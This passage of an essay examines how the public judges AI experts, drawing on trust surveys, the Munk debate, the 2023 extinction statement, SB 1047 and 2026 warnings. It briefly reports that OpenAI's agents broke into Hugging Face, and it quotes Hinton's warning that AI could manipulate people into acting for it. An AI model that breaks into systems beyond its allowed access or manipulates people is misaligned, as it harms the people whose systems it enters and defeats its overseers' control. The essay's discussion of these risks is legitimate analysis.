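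| Wants his research to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

The last four authors were all neurologists with doctorates who did university research, yet participants rated the one accused of chasing profit more than a point lower on expertise than the one who wanted to help patients. Knowledge raised ratings of integrity much less than ratings of expertise. The professor scored 2.57 points higher than the student on expertise but only 0.37 points higher on integrity.

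Some of this is reasonable, because a researcher who releases a drug without adequately studying its side effects may be a poor scientist as well as a selfish one. But an accusation about motives can also make an audience underestimate what someone knows. The participants were mostly young, three quarters were women, and the neurologists were fictional, so the size of the effect may be different for an executive or a campaigner in a debate about AI.

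People generally rate scientists higher for competence than for other qualities. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports an average score of 3.62 out of 5 for trust in scientists and 4.02 for their competence. *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts during the Covid-19 pandemic, summarises earlier research in which people rated scientists' competence above their benevolence and integrity, and rated their openness lowest.

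The gap is wider for AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of national samples of American adults, the most recent covering 1,716 people in February 2025. Each answer received a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means respondents thought the science was causing them.

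| | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists scored 0.26 points below scientists in general for competence but 0.59 points below them for trustworthiness. An AI researcher who responds to public distrust by explaining more mathematics is therefore mostly defending her competence, the quality people doubt least. The survey doesn't show what would work better. It also doesn't show whom the respondents had in mind, since "AI scientists" could mean university statisticians like Rush or the staff of OpenAI.

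Americans' opinions of AI scientists also divided less along political lines than their opinions of other scientists. Walter and colleagues combined all the answers into one score. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023, but rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025. Political ideology explained about 2 percent of the variation in opinions of AI scientists. These opinions may have changed since the incidents and political arguments of 2026.

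Americans don't trust officials on AI much more than they trust scientists. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

### The vote at the Munk Debate

Debates with a vote before and after seem to directly measure how an audience responds to experts. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. About 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and about 64 percent afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side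 that gains votes, so the sceptics won although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

It is hard to tell from a net change of three points how many people the speakers persuaded. The result would be the same if 3 percent of the audience switched from yes to no and nobody switched the other way, or if 20 percent switched to no and 17 percent to yes. The vote also doesn't show why people switched. They could have found an argument convincing, disliked a speaker, or voted tactically to help one side win. And people who buy tickets to a debate on whether AI threatens humanity may be more worried about it than most people are.

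The result is still useful evidence against the simple idea that hearing from eminent experts changes the public's mind. Two Turing Award winners argued opposite sides, so listeners who had come to learn what the experts thought found that they disagreed, and the total changed very little.

### What did the signatories of the 2023 statement believe?

The argument over experts was already public a few weeks before the debate. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press on a conference in early May where Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, said that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He said that these systems would learn to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli, and that even if they couldn't pull levers themselves, they could get people to do it.

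Hinton's standing came from his decades of research on neural networks. Aidan Gomez, who disagreed with him about AI's dangers, had a comparable claim to expertise. He helped invent the transformer, the design behind current language models. Gomez called such fears "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. He was chief executive of Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. Anyone who wanted to follow the person who best understood the mathematics would have had trouble choosing between them.

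Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, made a different objection. She asked why Hinton had not spoken out while he had power at Google, especially after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. Mitchell also accused him of skipping over discrimination and hate speech to worry about something further off. She didn't dispute his knowledge. Her first complaint concerned his integrity, in the terms Hendriks and colleagues use, and her second concerned which harms deserve attention. Neither is evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. But if audiences behave like the participants who rated the neurologists, the complaints will have led some of them to think Hinton knew less about that risk.

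In a one-sentence statement published at the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety called the danger of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The BBC reported in its headline that "experts warn" AI could lead to extinction.

One of those experts, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, was surprised to read this. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote the same week that he did not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He thought its risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, which was serious but no reason to panic, and he had taken that to be the statement's meaning. He admitted he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and less to the comparison, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

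Schneier's misreading was careless, as he says, but people with very different views can easily sign the sentence because it calls for priority without giving a probability. Suppose one signatory puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent and another at 0.1 percent. With eight billion people alive, even 0.1 percent amounts to eight million expected deaths, so both can sincerely call reducing the risk a global priority. A reader who sees both names on the list can't tell that their estimates differ 200-fold. Surveys in which researchers each give a number have their own problems, but they don't hide this kind of disagreement.

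The philosopher Seth Lazar, the technologist Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that most signatories probably believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. If so, they said, more urgent harms deserved more weight. Schneier agreed. The claim about the signatories' views was a guess, and nothing in the statement could be used to correct it.

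Schneier's readers argued about AI in the comments. One wrote that it was inert zeroes and ones, "totally risk-free to humans". Another thought it dangerous because nobody, including its creators, can look at the weights and say what they mean. Several said AI was just something simpler, such as an old chatbot with a bigger database, and one reader replied that human brains are "just connected neurons" too. None of them cited the list of signatories as a reason to change their minds, but people who comment on a security expert's blog are not a typical audience.

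Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning about the risk of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament that September. The European Union was already working on its AI law before the statement appeared, so her speech shows that the wording reached a powerful official, but not that it changed the law.

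### California's SB 1047

A year later, experts had to take sides on a much more specific proposal, the Californian bill SB 1047, which would have applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause disasters such as mass casualties, keep the means to shut them down, and accept legal liability if they neglected these duties and serious harm followed. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement, helped to draft the bill. Bareis and colleagues object to the bill's framing as alarmist and quote a description of the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

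Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it, although several of those companies opposed it. Other opponents included LeCun, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher whose collection of labelled images helped start the boom in neural networks. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li when she called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed.

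Pelosi may have been right about the bill, but its supporters could cite experts just as impressive as hers. The researchers disagreed mostly about questions that were not technical. Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of a technology instead of the technology itself, since an electric motor can power a blender or a guided bomb. Li argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She also thought that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would discourage companies from publishing models that universities and small firms could adapt. Supporters replied that the bill applied only to the most expensive models, and that companies that said their products might be dangerous should be willing to test them.

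A lawyer or an economist might be better able than any of these researchers to judge how the threat of liability would affect a company's decisions. Expertise in machine learning was relevant to other parts of the dispute, such as whether the cost of training a model is a good guide to its danger. A company that spent $90 million on a model that is very good at designing viruses could escape the rules, while one that spent $110 million on a model that mainly translates documents would have to comply. A researcher can say how likely such cases are, but legislators have to decide how many mistakes of each kind to tolerate.

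Opinion polls gave conflicting results on whether the public wanted the bill. Polls commissioned by its supporters found large majorities in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, commissioned a poll that described the bill much less favourably and found more people against it than for it. Few respondents can have known much about the bill beforehand, so the wording probably had a large effect on their answers.

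The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting.

He announced at the same time that Li and other specialists would help the state work out a better approach. Large technology companies and members of Congress from his own party had also lobbied against the bill, and he may have had reasons he didn't publish, so the veto doesn't establish that he simply believed Li over Hinton. A year later, with experts still divided over the risk of catastrophe, he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

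### Warnings and a voluntary accord in 2026

In 2026 employees of AI laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would develop better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Hinton also briefed Congress.

There were different reasons to listen to the people behind these warnings. Employees of the laboratories can see systems that the public can't. Hinton and Bengio are among the founders of the field, and neither works for a large AI company. Pachocki and Clark know what their companies' models can do, but those companies stand to gain from a reputation for building powerful ones. A paper from both outsiders and insiders is better evidence than one from a single company, and it would be better still if it included former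 sceptics.

Insiders also have a stronger claim to expertise on whether AI is speeding up AI research than on many other questions about AI risk. They can observe this at work, and outsiders with access can check it, as METR did at Anthropic. But a member of Congress who has served for twenty years may know more than Hinton about whether governments could cope with the consequences.

President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, and a voluntary accord with leading AI companies followed. A president has the authority to make such a decision whether or not he understands neural networks. Voters elect politicians partly to weigh risks against benefits, and someone could accept every forecast in the September paper and still think guardrails would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits. But a politician who rejects guardrails because he thinks the danger is small is making a factual claim, and winning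 an election is not evidence that the claim is true.

The order of events is not enough to show that eminent scientists changed the president's mind. By September the public also knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which could have worried officials who had never heard of the paper. The companies had their own reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement to a law. Because the accord was voluntary, Trump could agree to it without giving up his opposition to compulsory rules. Its value will depend on whether companies keep to it when doing so means delaying a profitable product.

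### Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them?

Many people suspect a sales pitch when the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone and keeps building it. Bareis and colleagues make a version of this charge, arguing that sensational claims about AI's abilities bring the people who make them attention, political power and investment. They call this "strategic opportunism".

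Warnings about AI could benefit the companies that build it in at least three ways. A warning makes the product sound powerful, which may attract investors. It may also lead to regulation that keeps out competitors. Suppose obeying a safety law costs any developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Talk of extinction may also distract people from harms that companies are already causing, which was part of Margaret Mitchell's complaint about Hinton.

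The investor Marc Andreessen made the point about competitors in a 2023 essay in favour of rapid AI development. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers gained from it by selling illegal drink. In his version, sincere campaigners are the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from competition are the bootleggers. Bareis and colleagues name Andreessen among the people whose political connections helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. He doesn't belong on that list, whatever his influence, because his essay attacks the idea that AI will kill us.

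A review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, chosen from an initial 233 search results, found many speculative claims. Some of the papers, for example, defined dangerous AI by whether it was conscious, without showing that a conscious machine was possible or that only a conscious one could escape control. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it is not really evidence about who profits from warnings. Showing that warnings enrich companies would require looking at what happens to the companies' investment, sales or legal obligations after they issue them. The review also left out blogs, books and company reports, where many of the best-known arguments about AI risk first appeared.

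People often point out, correctly, that a speaker's motive doesn't make a claim false. But if a chief executive would warn that AI is dangerous whether or not it was, the warning is no evidence either way. Listeners should look instead to people who don't gain from the warning, such as Bengio, who never took a job with a technology giant, or to evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

Many companies don't behave as the theory of regulatory capture predicts. SB 1047 gave them a good opportunity to support strict rules that would keep out competitors, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and only after amendments had weakened it. Not all companies gain from alarm about AI, either. Gomez, who runs an AI company, thought alarm harmed practical policy, and Meta had reason to fear rules that would make it harder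 to publish its models for anyone to download.

This counts against the idea that AI companies wanted that law, but a critic can adapt the charge. A company that signed a sentence about extinction, which costs nothing, but resisted a law that would be very expensive to follow, as OpenAI did, may have enjoyed a reputation for responsibility without the expense of complying. Its executives might answer that they took the danger seriously but thought the federal government should handle it, which was OpenAI's stated reason. Supporting a strict federal law that would cost the company money would be good evidence that they meant it.

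The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI that described either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but did not become less worried about present harms, which most participants already found more worrying. So people seem able to worry about both, at least in the short run. A parliamentary committee with time for only one AI bill in a year would still have to choose which to address.
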